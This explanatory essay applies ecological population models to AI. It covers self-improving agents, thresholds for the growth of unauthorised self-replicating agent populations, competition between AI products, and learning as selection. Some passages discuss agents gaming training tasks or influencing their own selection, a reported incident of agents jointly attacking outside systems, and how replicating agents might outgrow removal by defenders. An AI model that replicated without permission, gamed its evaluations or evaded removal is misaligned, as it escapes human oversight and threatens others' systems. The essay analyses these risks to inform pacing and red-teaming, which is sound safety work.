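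The researchers then moved evolved agents to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They chose the agents whose descendants had improved most, giving less weight to gains that came many generations later. Both these agents and the original agent scored 0 on the new task. After 50 rounds in which the designing part stayed fixed, the best of the evolved agents' descendants scored 0.63, while those of the original agent still scored 0. Transferring only the designing part gave 0.62, and transferring only the task-solving part gave 0.10. So agents with the same score can differ greatly in how good their descendants will be. But the advantage may not last, because after 200 rounds in which the designing part could also evolve, the two groups reached 0.64 and 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant.

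A computer can objectively score predictions of conference decisions, but the decisions themselves are human judgements. Zhang and colleagues kept the final test tasks hidden from the agents, but they note that this doesn't stop agents from gaming the training tasks. In their main experiments, people still wrote the rules for choosing parents and evaluating agents, so these agents remained domesticated. The researchers have also begun to test agents that can modify the rule for choosing parents. If such agents worked without supervision, they could influence their own fitness, and Harris's assumption that people control f would no longer hold.

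## When would a population of AI agents grow, and when would it die out?

Harris's theory predicts which programs will make up a population, but the people who supply the computing power determine its total size. If agents could multiply without permission, the population's size would also depend on their abilities. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model this possibility with an equation for the number of agents rather than each program's share of the population. Their main result is that a large group of agents could grow even though a small group of the same agents would die out. They were responding partly to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents shared discoveries on a message board and jointly attacked outside systems.

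### Additions and losses

A unit in this model is an active AI system that can help add more units. Copying a file of weights adds a unit only if the copy runs and can help add more. A controller and its subagents count as one unit if they act as one system. An existing AI system that the agents recruit also counts as an addition, so new units need not descend from earlier ones. A unit leaves the population when it runs out of computing budget, it loses access to resources, or an operator shuts it down.

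Suppose first that every unit works alone. Let q be the probability that one unit's attempt to add others succeeds, κ the average number of units that a success adds, and μ the fraction of existing units lost in the time one attempt takes. If we measure time in intervals of that length, N units add κqN units per interval and lose μN, so

dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

This is exponential growth with r = κq − μ. The population grows if q is above μ/κ and shrinks if q is below it. If κ = 0.5 and μ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.2. After 20 intervals, the population falls to 37 percent of its starting size if q is 0.1 and grows to 2.7 times its starting size if q is 0.3. These proportions are the same whether the population starts with 10 units or 10,000, because additions and losses are both proportional to N.

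### The Allee effect

In logistic growth, growth per member is highest when the population is small. But the ecologist Warder Allee noticed that animals sometimes do better in groups. In 1932 he and Bowen reported that goldfish in water containing colloidal silver survived longer in a group than alone. Biologists now call it an Allee effect when growth per member rises with population size. If the effect is weak, small populations still grow, but more slowly. If it is strong, a population shrinks when it is below a critical size and grows when it is above that size.

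Crawley and Tanaka obtain a strong Allee effect by letting the units collaborate. All N units now make one joint attempt per interval, which succeeds with probability p(N) and then adds κN units:

dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

The threshold for success is still μ/κ, now written p_crit. But if p(N) rises with N, it may cross this threshold as the population grows, even if the individual agents don't improve.

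To work out how p(N) might rise, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a tree of possible decisions. They make three assumptions, each relative to a group of N_ref units with a success rate, p_ref, that testers have already measured.

1. Searching a little deeper always solves the same fraction of the cases that are still failing. The failure rate therefore falls exponentially with depth d: 1 − p = (1 − p_ref)e^(−ρ(d − d_ref)), where ρ sets how fast it falls.
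2. Each extra level of depth multiplies the number of paths, and so the work C, by a factor b. The extra depth that a group can afford is then ln(C/C_ref)/ln b.
3. Useful work is proportional to the number of units, so C/C_ref = N/N_ref.

Substituting the third assumption into the second, and the second into the first, gives

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β), where β = ρ/ln b

β is the collaboration gain. Setting p(N) equal to p_crit and solving for N gives the critical size:

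N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)]^(1/β)

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents succeed 10 percent of the time, the threshold is 20 percent and the gain is 0.035, so the failure rate must fall from 90 to 80 percent. Each doubling of the population removes 2.4 percent of the remaining failures, so this takes nearly five doublings. The critical size is 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463. The table below again uses κ = 0.5 and μ = 0.1.

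| Units | Chance of success | Expected additions per interval | Expected losses per interval | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.0% | 0.8 | 1.6 | −5.0% |
| 100 | 15.6% | 7.8 | 10 | −2.2% |
| 463 | 20.0% | 46.3 | 46.3 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | 111 | 100 | +1.1% |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | 1,408 | 1,000 | +4.1% |

Crawley and Tanaka call growth above the critical size "takeoff", but with these numbers it starts slowly. A population of 500 would need about 166 intervals to double.

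Chance also matters more here than the equation suggests, because all units share the outcome of a single attempt. Suppose a success always adds exactly half as many units as there already are. At the critical size, the population then grows by 40 percent after one attempt in five and shrinks by 10 percent after the other four. Its average size stays the same, but a typical run of ten intervals has two successes and eight failures, which leaves 1.4² × 0.9⁸, or 84 percent, of the original units. The population would typically grow only above about 1,890 units. The gap between the average and typical outcomes narrows if each attempt changes the population by less.

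### How accurately could testers estimate the critical size?

The formula raises a ratio to the power 1/β, which is almost 29 in the example, so small errors in the inputs become very large errors in the critical size.

| Collaboration gain | Chance of success with 32 agents | Critical size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0175 | 11.1% | 13,400 |
| 0.035 | 12.2% | 463 |
| 0.07 | 14.3% | 86 |

If testers doubled the group from 16 to 32 agents, they would need thousands of trials to distinguish a success rate of 11.1 percent from one of 12.2 percent, yet the critical sizes calculated from these rates differ by a factor of 29. Even if testers knew the gain exactly, they would still need to measure p_ref precisely. If 16 agents succeeded in 10 out of 100 trials, a 95 percent confidence interval for their true success rate would run from 5.5 to 17.4 percent, so the critical size could be anywhere from about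 40 to about 1,900.

Extending the curve below the reference size also requires care, because with a gain of 0.07 it would give groups of three or fewer agents a negative chance of success. Crawley and Tanaka say they don't intend the model to make precise predictions. The model is better evidence that a threshold could exist than of where one would be.

### When additions and losses depend on size

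Whether a threshold exists depends on how additions and losses change as the population grows. Crawley and Tanaka assume that a success adds units in proportion to the number already present, which would be reasonable if a success created an opportunity that every unit could use at once. They also assume that nothing the units need becomes scarce, and that each unit's risk of loss does not depend on the size of the population.

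Rows two to four of this table give alternatives for how useful work grows with N. The remaining rows change the additions or the losses instead, keeping κ = 0.5 and μ = 0.1 as starting values where they apply.

| Assumption | Populations that grow |
|---|---|
| Original example | Above 463 |
| Useful work rises as N^0.72 instead of N | Above 1,714 |
| Useful work levels off, on a scale of 1,500 units | Above 550 |
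| Useful work peaks at 1,500 units and then falls | From 761 to 2,610 |
| Units added per existing unit fall steadily, to zero at 100,000 units | From about 480 to 36,000 |
| Units added per existing unit fall steadily, to zero at 10,000 units | None |
| The fraction lost rises by one percentage point per 1,000 units | From about 865 to 1,990 |
| A success always adds 100 units | Below about 172 |

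Scarce resources create a second, upper boundary, above which a population shrinks. A population that starts growing therefore settles at this boundary instead of growing forever. If resources are scarce enough, the two boundaries meet and no population can grow. A risk of detection that rises with population size has a similar effect. This seems a more natural assumption than a constant risk, because a large group of unauthorised agents may well be easier to notice than a small one.

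The last row reverses the original result. If each success brings a fixed number of units, it adds proportionally less to a larger population. A population of 16 agents would then grow, one of 463 would shrink, and both would settle at about 172. A rising success rate therefore creates a critical size only if the rewards of success also grow fast enough with the population.

Bottlenecks can also remove the threshold. When useful work levels off, as in the third row, the chance of success levels off too, and may stay below the 20 percent needed. Crawley and Tanaka calculate that in this case every population shrinks if the gain is 0.0259 or less. Halving the gain from 0.035 would therefore rule out takeoff, whereas in the original model it only moves the critical size to 13,400.

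### Fixed composition

Crawley and Tanaka allow units to differ but assume that the mix stays constant as the population grows, so the average unit never changes. This simplifies the model, but it rules out selection and so could make a population look safer than it is.

In one example with κ = 0.5 and μ = 0.1, 1,000 units work independently. Of these, 900 succeed 15 percent of the time and 100 succeed 25 percent of the time. The average success rate is 16 percent, below the 20 percent threshold, so a model with a fixed mix predicts steady decline, to about 172 units after 88 intervals. If new units instead inherit the success rate of the unit that added them, the weaker type shrinks by 2.5 percent per interval while the stronger type grows by 2.5 percent. The total falls to 600 after 44 intervals, then recovers to 1,000 after 88, even though no individual unit improves and none collaborate.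 By then 90 percent of the units are of the stronger type, and the population keeps growing.

Testers who tracked only the total population would have seen it shrink for the first 44 intervals. To predict the recovery, they would have needed to measure how units differ and whether new units inherit those differences.

### Do larger groups of agents achieve more?

Crawley and Tanaka had no direct measurements of how the chance of adding units rises with group size, so they supported their success curve with results from other tasks. In one of their sources, OpenAI's success rate on open mathematics problems rises roughly with the logarithm of the computing power used. However, OpenAI doesn't say how much of that computing power came from using more agents.

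The closest data come from OpenAI's tests of its GPT-5.6 Sol model in groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their curve to the results at five settings for how long the model reasons. The gain ranged from 0.025 to 0.069 on a cybersecurity benchmark and from 0.113 to 0.328 on a benchmark of difficult web searches. In the example above, these gains would give critical sizes from 23 to about 1,780. Each fit uses only three group sizes, so many other curves would pass through the same points. Neither benchmark tests whether agents can add units.

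In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research gave agents six hours to rebuild a program by observing how the original behaved. The agents chose their own tasks, shared notes and merged their work without a central controller. Over five difficult programs, the average share of tests passed rose from 19.3 percent with one agent to 20.7 with eight, 26.5 with 32 and 28.8 with 128. On one of them, the document converter pandoc, it rose from 33.9 percent with one agent to 50.9 with 128 and 55.1 with 1,024.

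In the pandoc runs, the gain is about 0.061 between 1 and 128 agents and 0.042 between 128 and 1,024. A constant-gain curve fitted to the results for 1 and 128 agents predicts 56.8 percent for 1,024 agents, close to the actual result. This supports the view that large groups can keep improving, but it may not apply to adding units, because a partly correct program still passes some tests, while an attempt to add units may fail because of one missing step.

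Each extra agent in this experiment also added computing power, so *PACE* (2026) warns that the apparent benefit of communication may come from the additional computing instead. This distinction hardly matters for the population model, because each new unit there would also bring its own resources.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams that had the same total computing budget. The best kind of team did 80.8 percent better than a single agent at financial analysis, which the agents could split into separate parts. The worst kind did 70.0 percent worse at planning in a crafting game, where each step depended on the last. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. Each team had to divide a fixed budget, so these losses,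 which seem to contradict the model, don't show that a population would do worse as it gained both agents and computing power.

A stronger challenge to the assumption that work grows in proportion to N comes from agents that duplicate one another. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, estimate how many independent agents a team is worth. If c is the correlation between the answers of any two members, the effective team size is

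N_eff = N/(1 + (N − 1)c)

If the correlation between agents is 0.5, a team of 30 has an effective size of 1.9, meaning it is worth 1.9 independent agents, and no team can be worth more than two. When 30 copies of a small open model debated hard multiple-choice questions, the effective size was about 1.2. On hard arithmetic problems, it was 1.8 with debate and about 6 when the agents revised their answers without seeing each other's. Combining models from three developers raised the maximum effective size on the multiple-choice questions from about 1.2 to 1.9.

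If useful work reached such a low ceiling, adding units would soon stop raising the chance of success, and there might be no critical size. But these agents were all answering the same question. The agents that rebuilt pandoc divided the work, which may be why adding more of them kept helping. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports an intermediate case, in which twenty agents running OpenAI's o3-mini completed 82 percent more tasks than ten did, although a measure of how efficiently they cooperated fell from 95 to 47 percent.

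Some tasks become harder as the group grows because every member has to get its part right. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), individual agents running on one model acted correctly 96 percent of the time, but all ten did so in only 69 percent of trials, close to the 66.5 percent (0.96¹⁰) expected if agents succeed or fail independently. Dividing the work is also difficult when information arrives gradually. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) found that single agents did better than teams at every level of capability when users supplied details one turn at a time.

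Tanaka's own team found an optimal group size in the Flag Game, in which each agent sees part of a national flag and the agents have to agree on the country. According to Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, groups of 16 did best. Smaller groups had too little evidence, and larger ones split into camps whose members confirmed one another's guesses. *Flag Game* (2026) cautions that such trends depend on the prompts, the way agents communicate and the rule for combining their answers.

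If agents work best in groups of 16, a population of 1,600 could still use its members well by dividing into 100 groups. But if each group succeeded 10 percent of the time and kept its discoveries to itself, the population would shrink at the same rate as a single group of 16. To benefit from its size, the population would have to share discoveries between groups without losing the advantages of small groups.

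### Pacing and testing

OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, while the largest group in its published results on cybersecurity tasks had 16. Crawley and Tanaka argue that evaluations of small groups therefore can't establish that larger deployments are safe. They propose "population pacing", in which developers increase the number of agents gradually, measure how capability changes, and stay below the estimated critical size. They see this as a complement to the proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to pace the growth of capability itself.

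They also propose "ecological red teaming". Red teaming means deliberately probing a system for dangerous behaviour, usually with a fixed number of agents. The ecological version would test whether the population could grow, by measuring the chance of success at different population sizes, how many units a success could support, and how quickly defenders remove unauthorised agents. In evaluations of self-replication, some recent models could complete much of the process, and in certain test environments all of it, but one successful copy does not show that additions would exceed losses.

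Developers would have to repeat these measurements for each new model. If a new model raised the success rate of 16 agents from 10 to 15 percent, the critical size in the example would drop from 463 to about 90, and a deployment of 200 agents would go from below the threshold to above it.

Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that large tests are expensive. A closed test environment can also reveal more about the agents than about the defences they would meet outside. Because the critical size is so uncertain, developers would need a wide safety margin, which could rule out many useful deployments if the true critical size were high or did not exist.

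Defenders could also raise the threshold. In the example, raising the share of units lost per interval from 10 to 15 percent would increase the critical size from 463 to about 21,000. If defenders removed at least half of the units per interval, the population could not grow even if every attempt succeeded, because a success adds only half as many units as already exist. This conclusion holds for any collaboration gain, but it depends on knowing how many units a success can add.

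## Can AI systems that compete or cooperate be modelled as an ecosystem?

Crawley and Tanaka model one population whose members help one another, which produces the Allee effect in their model. Most AI systems also operate alongside other kinds of system. Two assistants may attract the same users, their developers may bid for the same chips, and a coding tool may bring customers to the model it runs on. The Lotka-Volterra equations can describe several such populations at once and predict which competitors will coexist, provided that each population's effects on the others stay constant. That assumption may not hold for AI systems, because developers change their products every few months.

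### Two assistants in one market

Let N_A and N_B be the numbers of regular users, in millions, of two AI assistants called A and B. Users are not organisms, but they measure the size of each product, much as tonnes measure a stock of fish. For two competitors, the equations are

dN_A/dt = r_A N_A [1 − (N_A + c_AB N_B)/K_A]

dN_B/dt = r_B N_B [1 − (N_B + c_BA N_A)/K_B]

As in logistic growth, r_A is A's growth rate when it has few users, and K_A is its capacity, the number of users it would reach alone. The competition coefficient c_AB is how much one more user of B slows A's growth, relative to one more user of A. r_B, K_B and c_BA are the corresponding quantities for B.

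Suppose the capacities are 100 for A and 80 for B, c_AB is 0.6 and c_BA is 0.5. Both products stop changing when N_A + 0.6N_B = 100 and N_B + 0.5N_A = 80. Solving the two equations gives

N_A = (K_A − c_AB K_B)/(1 − c_AB c_BA) = (100 − 48)/0.7 = 74.3

N_B = (K_B − c_BA K_A)/(1 − c_AB c_BA) = (80 − 50)/0.7 = 42.9

To find out whether this balance lasts, suppose that A has the market to itself, with 100 million users, and that B enters with a handful. The square bracket in B's equation is then 1 − 50/80, or 0.375. It is positive, so B grows. If B has the market to itself and A enters, A's bracket is 1 − 48/100, or 0.52, so A grows too. Neither can eliminate the other, and they settle at about 74 and 43 million users. In general, the two coexist if

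c_AB < K_A/K_B and c_BA < K_B/K_A

With these capacities, the limits are 1.25 and 0.8. If c_BA rises to 0.9, the bracket in B's equation becomes 1 − 90/80, or −0.125, when B is a newcomer. B then loses users however few it has, and A ends up with 100 million users. The other combinations of values above and below the limits give two more outcomes.

| Effect of B on A (c_AB) | Effect of A on B (c_BA) | Outcome |
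|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | Both persist, at 74 and 43 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | A reaches 100 and B disappears |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | B reaches 80 and A disappears |
| 1.5 | 0.9 | One disappears, and the starting numbers decide which |

Growth rates don't appear in the conditions for coexistence, so a product that spreads fast can still lose. Multiplying the two conditions shows that coexistence also requires c_AB c_BA to be less than 1. Loosely, each product must limit its own growth more than it limits its rival's. *Invariance of Competition Outcomes in Hypergraph Competitive Dynamics* (2026) reaches a similar result for many competing neurons. The ratio of a neuron's self-inhibition to its inhibition of others determines whether one neuron wins or several stay active, even when neurons interact in groups larger than pairs.

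### What would capacity and competition mean for AI?

Both terms can be calculated from computing power. Suppose the assistants share 100,000 servers and nothing else limits them. A million users need 1,000 servers on A and 1,250 on B. Alone, A could serve 100 million people and B 80 million, which are the capacities in the example. But each user of B uses as much server capacity as 1.25 users of A, so c_AB is 1.25 and c_BA is 0.8. These values lie exactly on the boundary between coexistence and exclusion. Any mix of users that fills the servers can persist, but even a slight lasting advantage, such as a developer's willingness to pay a little more per server, would let one product take over. For the coefficients to be as low as 0.6 and 0.5, the assistants have to differ in something besides their use of servers, such as the people they suit.

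If the products compete for users, c_BA is the fraction of A's lost users who move to B. Economists call this fraction the diversion ratio and estimate it from price changes, outages and withdrawals. Suppose A shuts down while the two coexist. B grows from 42.9 to 80 million users, a gain of 37.1 million, which is half of the 74.3 million that A had, so c_BA is 0.5. The other coefficient, c_AB, can be calculated from a launch. If A has 100 million users before B arrives and 74.3 million once B has settled at 42.9 million, c_AB is 25.7/42.9, or 0.6.

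These calculations assume fixed capacities, but capacities change in a growing market. Suppose both capacities double while B is establishing itself. A then settles at 148.6 million users and B at 85.7 million. An analyst who compares A's new size with its old one calculates a coefficient of (100 − 148.6)/85.7, or −0.57, and concludes that B is helping A, although the true coefficient is still 0.6.

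A good fit to the equations doesn't show how the products affect each other. *Majority consensus thresholds in competitive Lotka--Volterra populations* (2024) notes that several biological mechanisms lead to the same equations. Its own version assumes that competitors harm one another directly. Two groups of agents that sabotaged each other might therefore produce the same curves as two products that merely competed for the same customers, though the sabotage would be far more worrying.

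### Do AI models displace one another?

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied what happened to existing models when new ones appeared. He used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives app developers access to hundreds of models and publishes how many tokens, or fragments of text, each one processes. The data ran from January to April 2025 and covered three major releases.

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly fell, while use of DeepSeek, GPT-4o and a Llama model showed no obvious change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly overtook the models Fradkin compared it with, but none of them lost use as it grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was initially free but rationed, also grew without visibly displacing others. These results, interpreted as competition coefficients, suggest strong competition between successive versions of Claude and little between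 model families.

The second half of that reading is less certain, because OpenRouter's total traffic grew from around 50 billion to more than 250 billion tokens a day over the same period. That growth could hide losses to a rival, as in the example with doubled capacities. Fradkin acknowledges that his method assumes that nothing else large changes at the time of a release and that releases don't draw people to OpenRouter itself. The data also overrepresent programming and role-play and leave out people who use ChatGPT directly.

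Customers using several models at once could be one reason that competition between families is weak. Fradkin found that four popular apps, two for coding and two for chat, each used a mix of models. But an app's total combines many customers, each of whom may use only one model. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that most firms concentrate on a single model, although a growing share use more than one. They also found that no model dominates across all uses and that the leading models change often. Models may therefore coexist more because customers have different needs than because each customer divides work among several models.

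Use has since spread across more suppliers. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) measured this spread with the effective number of models, 1/Σᵢxᵢ², where xᵢ is each model's share of tokens. Ten models with equal shares give 10, while two assistants with 74 million and 43 million users give 1.87. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number on OpenRouter rose 2.4-fold for models and 2.7-fold for developers. Quality also converged. On LM Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, the gap between the best and tenth-best models shrank by 53 percent between July 2024 and September 2026.

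This is evidence against a single model excluding all the others. It is weaker evidence for stable coexistence, because new models might be arriving faster than old ones disappear. The conclusion also depends on whether an analyst counts model families or versions. Anthropic's Sonnet family kept its place while one version of it displaced another, which would look like coexistence in a count of families but exclusion in a count of versions.

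A game in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) suggests how similar models could coexist. Each player chooses a language model and uses it to compete with the other players. For every pair of models tested, some players chose each model once there were enough players, even when both were Llama models. The model that did better in isolation lost market share under competition. This fits the Lotka-Volterra condition for coexistence if players who use the same model produce similar answers and so compete hardest with each other.

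### Products that help each other

A negative competition coefficient means that one product increases the number of users another can reach. If both coefficients in the example are −0.5, A settles at 187 million users and B at 173 million, each far above what it could reach alone. If both are −1.1, the coefficients multiplied together exceed 1, and both user populations grow without limit. No real market has unlimited users, so the equations need a further limit when products strongly help each other.

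A coding app and the model behind it could plausibly help each other in this way. Fradkin found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most popular model in both coding apps he examined. A better app could therefore bring the model more users, and a better model could attract more users to the app. But his data don't separate these effects from the general growth in AI coding.

### Could ecological quantities warn of risk?

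Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ecology of AI Risk*, propose assessing the risks of AI applications with indicators they derive from theoretical ecology. They illustrate the method with three indicators from population and ecosystem models, and discuss the limitations of their analysis and what it could mean for AI governance.

The two assistants show how a quantity from an ecological model could serve as a warning. Suppose a regulator worries that everyone will come to depend on one supplier. A has 100 million users and B has not yet launched. If both products grow at a rate of 0.5 per week when small and unopposed, a newcomer with B's properties grows at

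0.5 × (1 − c_BA K_A/K_B)

The newcomer's user base grows by about 21 percent a week when c_BA is 0.5 and shrinks by about 6 percent a week when it is 0.9. This growth rate can show whether the market is still open to competitors, but user numbers before the launch can't, because they are the same in both cases. A regulator could estimate this rate from how small entrants fare. But an entrant that failed because it was bad would look much like one that A had shut out, so the estimate would need many entrants or a good independent measure of their quality.

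### Predators that learn

The equations also cover populations in which one lives off the other. If X is the number of prey and Y the number of predators,

dX/dt = X(a − bY)

dY/dt = Y(eX − m)

Here a is the prey's birth rate, and m is the predators' death rate when they have no food. The constant b is how much each predator reduces the prey, and e is how much each prey animal benefits the predators. When prey are plentiful, the predators multiply and reduce the prey. The predators then go hungry and decline until the prey recover. Both populations rise and fall in cycles, with the predators about a quarter of a cycle behind.

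In *A Study of AI Population Dynamics with Million-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017) tested whether learning agents would produce such cycles. They placed 10,000 predators and 5,000 prey on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 squares. Prey bred at a constant rate. Predators lost a hundredth of their full health at each step and recovered by eating. Hunting in groups improved their chances, but they had to share the catch. The predators learned by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. They shared one neural network, which took each predator's surroundings and identity code as input, so they could act differently.

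The two populations cycled much as the equations predict, but the constants that Yang and colleagues fitted to the simulation matched it less closely than the shape of the curves did. When the researchers raised the prey's true birth rate by two thirds, from 0.006 to 0.01, the fitted rate rose by only 28 percent, from 0.0067 to 0.0086. A predator that never eats runs out of health in 100 steps, whereas the fitted death rate of 0.001 implies an average lifetime of 1,000 steps without prey. Births among the predators may explain part of this difference.

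In another test, the researchers moved predators that had learned among the slower-breeding prey to the world with the faster-breeding prey and switched learning off. The prey multiplied exponentially and the predators died out. When the predators could keep learning, they adapted and the cycles continued.

Yang and colleagues conclude that individual intelligence is the key to the cycles. But the equations produce cycles without any learning, so it seems safer to conclude only that these predators' old habits failed in a new environment. In the simulation, the prey filled the empty squares and the predators could no longer assemble into hunting groups, so e, the benefit that each prey animal brought, collapsed. With constant b and e, the equations predict that predators surrounded by so much food should multiply, which is the opposite of what happened. Learning had kept the equations roughly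 valid by letting the predators adjust.

The study's largest run tested grouping in a constant population of two million predators. The researchers alternately supplied "sheep", which only groups could catch, and "rabbits", which a predator could catch alone. The share of predators in groups fell to almost zero when rabbits arrived and jumped when sheep did. Neighbours were partners when the prey was sheep and competitors when it was rabbits, so no single coefficient could describe the effect of one predator on another.

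### Adversarial networks as predator and prey

A generative adversarial network trains two neural networks against each other. The generator produces artificial examples, such as pictures, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. In *Lotka-Volterra Model with Mutations and Generative Adversarial Networks*, Kozyrev (2024) treats the real data as grass, the discriminator as the prey that eats it and the generator as the predator, because training moves the generator towards the discriminator's model of the data while the discriminator moves away from the generator.

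Kozyrev imagines whole populations of both. Let D(y) be the number of discriminators with weights y, and G(z) the number of generators with weights z. With sums in place of his integrals, the model is

dD(y)/dt = mutation + A(y)D(y) − n_D D(y) Σ_z B(y,z)G(z)

dG(z)/dt = mutation − C G(z) + n_G G(z) Σ_y B(y,z)D(y)

A(y) is large if discriminator y fits the real data well. B(y,z) measures how efficiently generator z preys on discriminator y, and is large if z closely matches y. C is the rate at which generators die without prey, and n_D and n_G set the strength of predation. Mutation spreads each population to nearby weights.

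Kozyrev uses the model to explain why adversarial training resists overfitting. An overfitted network has learned accidental details of its training data and does badly on new data. Such a solution is a narrow peak, where a small change in the weights makes the network much worse. Discriminators crowded onto a narrow peak are easy prey for a generator that specialises in them, so predation pushes the population towards broader peaks, where solutions also work on new data. Mutation alone has a similar effect, as in the survival of the flattest, but Kozyrev argues that predation strengthens the effect.

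The argument is theoretical and comes with no experiment. An ordinary adversarial network also has only one generator and one discriminator, and neither reproduces or dies, so there are no population sizes to cycle. The weights themselves can cycle, however. Suppose the discriminator has a single weight u, the generator has a single weight v, and the discriminator tries to raise the product uv while the generator tries to lower it. If each follows its own slope,

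du/dt = v and dv/dt = −u

The point (u, v) then circles zero forever without getting closer. Kozyrev connects the possible lack of a resting point in such games with predator-prey cycles. He expects that the weights in his model could change along with the numbers. For ordinary networks, the comparison illustrates unstable training rather than providing a population model.

### Trading strategies as species

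Researchers have applied ecology to financial markets for much longer. In *Market force, ecology and evolution*, J. Doyne Farmer treated trading strategies as species and derived generalized Lotka-Volterra equations for the capital invested in them. In *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*, Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2020) later tested this idea in a simulated market with one stock and one bond.

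Three strategies compete in the simulation. Value investors buy the stock when it looks cheap relative to its dividends, trend followers buy when its price has been rising, and noise traders trade largely at random. A strategy's wealth plays the part of its population size, and profits feed back into that wealth. For each pair, the researchers calculated how strategy i's average return πᵢ changes when strategy j's share of wealth wⱼ increases:

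Gᵢⱼ = ∂πᵢ/∂wⱼ

Ecologists call the resulting table the community matrix. As with the Lotka-Volterra coefficients aᵢⱼ, the signs of its entries show whether two strategies compete, help each other or are predator and prey.

Near the balance point, where the three strategies earn equal returns, each benefits when either of the others grows, because any departure from balance creates mispriced trades that the other two can exploit. But when value investors hold 55 percent of the wealth, growth in trend followers slightly hurts them, while trend followers still gain from growth in value investors. Trend followers are then predators and value investors their prey, even though the trading rules are unchanged. Scholl and colleagues conclude that simple Lotka-Volterra equations are a poor approximation for this market.

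The ecological description was still useful, since the wealth of the three strategies accounted for 79 percent of the variation in price volatility in a simulated run of 200 years. But chance kept pushing the market far from its balance point, and returns were so noisy that it could take centuries to identify even a substantially better strategy. A model of AI products could likewise identify a balance point that the real market rarely reaches.

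Scholl and colleagues note that such studies of real markets are rare because they require data on who traded with whom. Studies of AI markets face the same difficulty, since total token counts can show that use of one model rose while use of another fell, but not whether customers switched between them.

### When developers redesign the competitors

In that simulated market, only the distribution of wealth altered the effects, but AI developers also change the competitors themselves. Suppose A and B have settled at 74 and 43 million users when A's developer copies the feature that made B distinctive. The coefficient c_BA jumps from 0.5 to 0.9. User numbers don't change immediately, so past data don't show that B will now be driven out of the market. An analyst who later fits one constant coefficient to both periods might get the average, 0.7, and predict coexistence at 90 and 17 million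 users, which is wrong for both the old and new versions of A.

Competition itself can prompt such redesigns. Raman and colleagues compared developers' new releases on LM Arena with the best rival model in each category, such as coding or creative writing. For every 10 points a developer had trailed in a category, its next release improved by about 4.8 points more. Developers therefore fix the weaknesses that leave room for rivals. If their products become more alike, competition coefficients should rise.

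They need not become alike, however. In one theoretical example by Raman and colleagues, two developers can each improve one skill four times as efficiently as the other skill, and their strong skills differ. Each developer can then do best by investing only in its strong skill. In another example, developers with very different methods end up with nearly identical mixes of skills. In the arena data, specialisation first increased and then decreased, although some developers kept the same relative strengths throughout. It is therefore hard to predict even whether the coefficients will rise or fall.

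How much this matters depends on whether users adjust faster than products change. In the original example, with both growth rates at 0.5 per week, once user numbers are near their balance, the remaining gap halves about every five weeks. The three releases Fradkin studied came about three and a half weeks apart on average. At that pace, users would close only about 40 percent of the gap before the next product changed the balance again. But Fradkin found that use of a new model settled within a few weeks, so actual adjustment may be quicker. In that case, the equations could describe the period between two releases fairly well.

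A modeller could treat every release as a new species, but each would have only a short series of data from which to estimate its coefficients. The modeller could instead make the coefficients depend on measured properties of the products, such as price, speed and relative skill at coding, and then calculate how a redesign would change them. To check that calculation, researchers would have to predict how many users each existing product will lose to a new release, then compare the prediction with records of which users switched.

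## When is machine learning mathematically the same as selection?

The predators in Yang and colleagues' simulation learned while their numbers changed, and their learning altered the coefficients of the population equations. Learning can also follow a population equation itself. In the simplest case, the types in the population are the actions a single learner might take, and each type's share is the probability that the learner takes that action. Rewards make some actions more probable, much as fitness makes some types more common.

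Comparisons of training with evolution differ in strength. They include identities, where two fields have different names for one object; theorems, which map one model onto another and preserve its solutions; and analogies, which share a form but break down under some conditions. Garrido-Merchán (2026) draws these distinctions in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* and complains that writers often present analogies as identities.

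### A learner that follows the replicator equation

The economist John Cross proposed a very simple learning rule in 1973. The learner picks an action at random according to its current probabilities and receives a reward u between 0 and 1. If it took action i, it updates the probabilities as follows:

xᵢ becomes xᵢ + αu(1 − xᵢ)

xⱼ becomes xⱼ − αuxⱼ, for every other action j

The step size α sets how fast the learner changes. Any positive reward makes the chosen action more probable, even if the action is a poor one. Good actions become the most probable over time because their probability rises more each time the learner takes them.

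The average change follows directly from the rule. Action i gains when the learner takes it, which happens with probability xᵢ, and loses when the learner takes some other action j:

E(Δxᵢ) = xᵢ · αuᵢ(1 − xᵢ) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ xⱼ · αuⱼxᵢ = αxᵢ(uᵢ − ū)

Here uᵢ is the reward for action i and ū is the average reward, Σⱼxⱼuⱼ. The right-hand side is the replicator equation multiplied by α, with reward in place of growth rate.

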